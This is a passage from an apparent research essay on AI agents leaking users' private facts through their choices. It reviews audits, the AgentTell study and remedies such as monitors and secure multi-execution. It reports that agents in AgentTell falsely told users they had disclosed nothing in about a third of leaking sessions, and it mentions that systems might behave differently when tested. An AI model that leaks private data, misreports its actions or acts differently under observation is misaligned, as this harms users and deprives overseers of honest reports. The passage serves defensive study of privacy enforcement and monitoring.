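Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task in 80 episodes. They kept the free and busy slots the same and changed only the hidden reason. They required the model to share slots in most episodes, so it couldn't pass by refusing. They found no leaks, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7% per episode.

An initial analysis reported a statistically significant leak that persisted across random seeds. In the raw outputs, however, the assistant had offered identical slots under both reasons. The analysis software had counted a word that appeared more often in one condition because of a difference in phrasing. Comparing only the details the policy covers removed the signal.

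Xu made a comparable mistake. In an early version of the customer test, the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, so a monitor could beat chance without comparing runs. Two language models had certified all 40 kinds of detail as free of clues. Correcting the mistake invalidated three of the paper's findings. Both mistakes came from comparing something other than the intended disclosure, and neither was visible in the headline statistics.

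Sonnet's clean audit may not extend to other kinds of choice. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that operate a web browser. The user tells the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent then learns a private fact on one site and does a task on another, where it can choose between options tied to particular facts and a general option that works equally well. For example, it reads that the user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for a community event either through the union or without naming an organisation.

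The agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose a given option only 1.2% of the time when the user's private fact was different, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Every model, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, leaked in more than half of its sessions. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing.

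The two tests probably gave different results because of what the private fact suggests. A help page for the user's own subscription plan looks more useful than a general one, while an interview gives the assistant no obvious reason to prefer slot 11. Within AgentTell, the effect also varied with the kind of fact. Knowing a personal attribute or account setting raised the rate of matching choices by 73 to 96 percentage points over sessions in which the agent knew no secret, but knowing the user's bank or health provider raised it by only about 3 points. The websites were simple and synthetic, so the rates on real ones may differ.

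### Choosing a response

False alarms sometimes do little harm. In AgentTell's tasks, a monitor with access to the secret could flag any option that names it. Agents given no secret chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions, so this monitor would have flagged at most 12.8% of those sessions. A wrongly blocked agent could still have taken the general option. The scheduling task has no such option, so a monitor that blocked every offer made after the assistant had read the reasons would stop the assistant from arranging meetings.

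An offline audit can cover many runs with deliberately varied reasons, and researchers have time to read the outputs. But it can't stop a disclosure, and a clean result applies only to the model and setup tested, so researchers would need to repeat the audit whenever either changes. Xu adds that a system might recognise a test and behave differently.

Comparing runs during use can stop a disclosure, but it requires at least one extra run each time, with altered private data and tools that won't send a second email. Someone must then decide which differences count as leaks. In Xu's test, monitors that compared only the detail the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Monitors told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses. Runtime comparison therefore seems best suited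 to short, structured outputs, such as a slot number and a recipient.

The remaining option is to generate the disclosure from authorised data only, which leaves no violation to detect. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens proposed running a program once for each security level. For the assistant, one run would receive only the free and busy slots and write to colleagues, while another would receive the whole calendar and write only to the user. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that no method can detect noninterference violations exactly, either before or while a program runs. It also notes that all known ways of enforcing noninterference without false alarms use several executions like this.

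If the assistant only has to write to colleagues, one run is enough. The developer can have the calendar tool return free and busy slots without the reasons, just as the invoice agent's ledger could return only totals. The reasons must also stay out of the assistant's memory and earlier conversation, since the agents in AgentTell leaked facts they had carried over from a previous website.

This restriction should cover how an agent chooses what to send, as well as the message itself. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which a scheduling agent sends a coordinator just one feasible slot, with limits on forwarding and storage. The message leaves out why someone is busy, but the agent that picks the slot knows the reason, so its choice could depend on it. Xu, Fan and colleagues also warn that a pattern of available times may reveal the reason.

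More general systems can enforce noninterference for whole agent programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language with a machine-checked proof that covers every program written in it, including agents that generate and run code. But strict enforcement can make agents less useful. The paper reports that CaMeL, an earlier system it compares against, loses half its utility when its policy checks are on.

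For ordinary scheduling, withholding the reasons seems clearly the best choice. It makes the assistant somewhat less helpful, because it can no longer leave the user an hour to recover after an interview. The user can mostly make up for this by marking the hour as busy, which makes it part of the authorised view. Another option is to require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, which removes its discretion. The offer then depends only on authorised data, and a monitor can check it from a single run.

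Neither remedy works when the agent needs the private reasons to do its job, for instance to decide which appointments it can move. In that case, the developer could audit the agent before release and after each model change, and compare runs during use to check for the few disclosures that would do serious harm.
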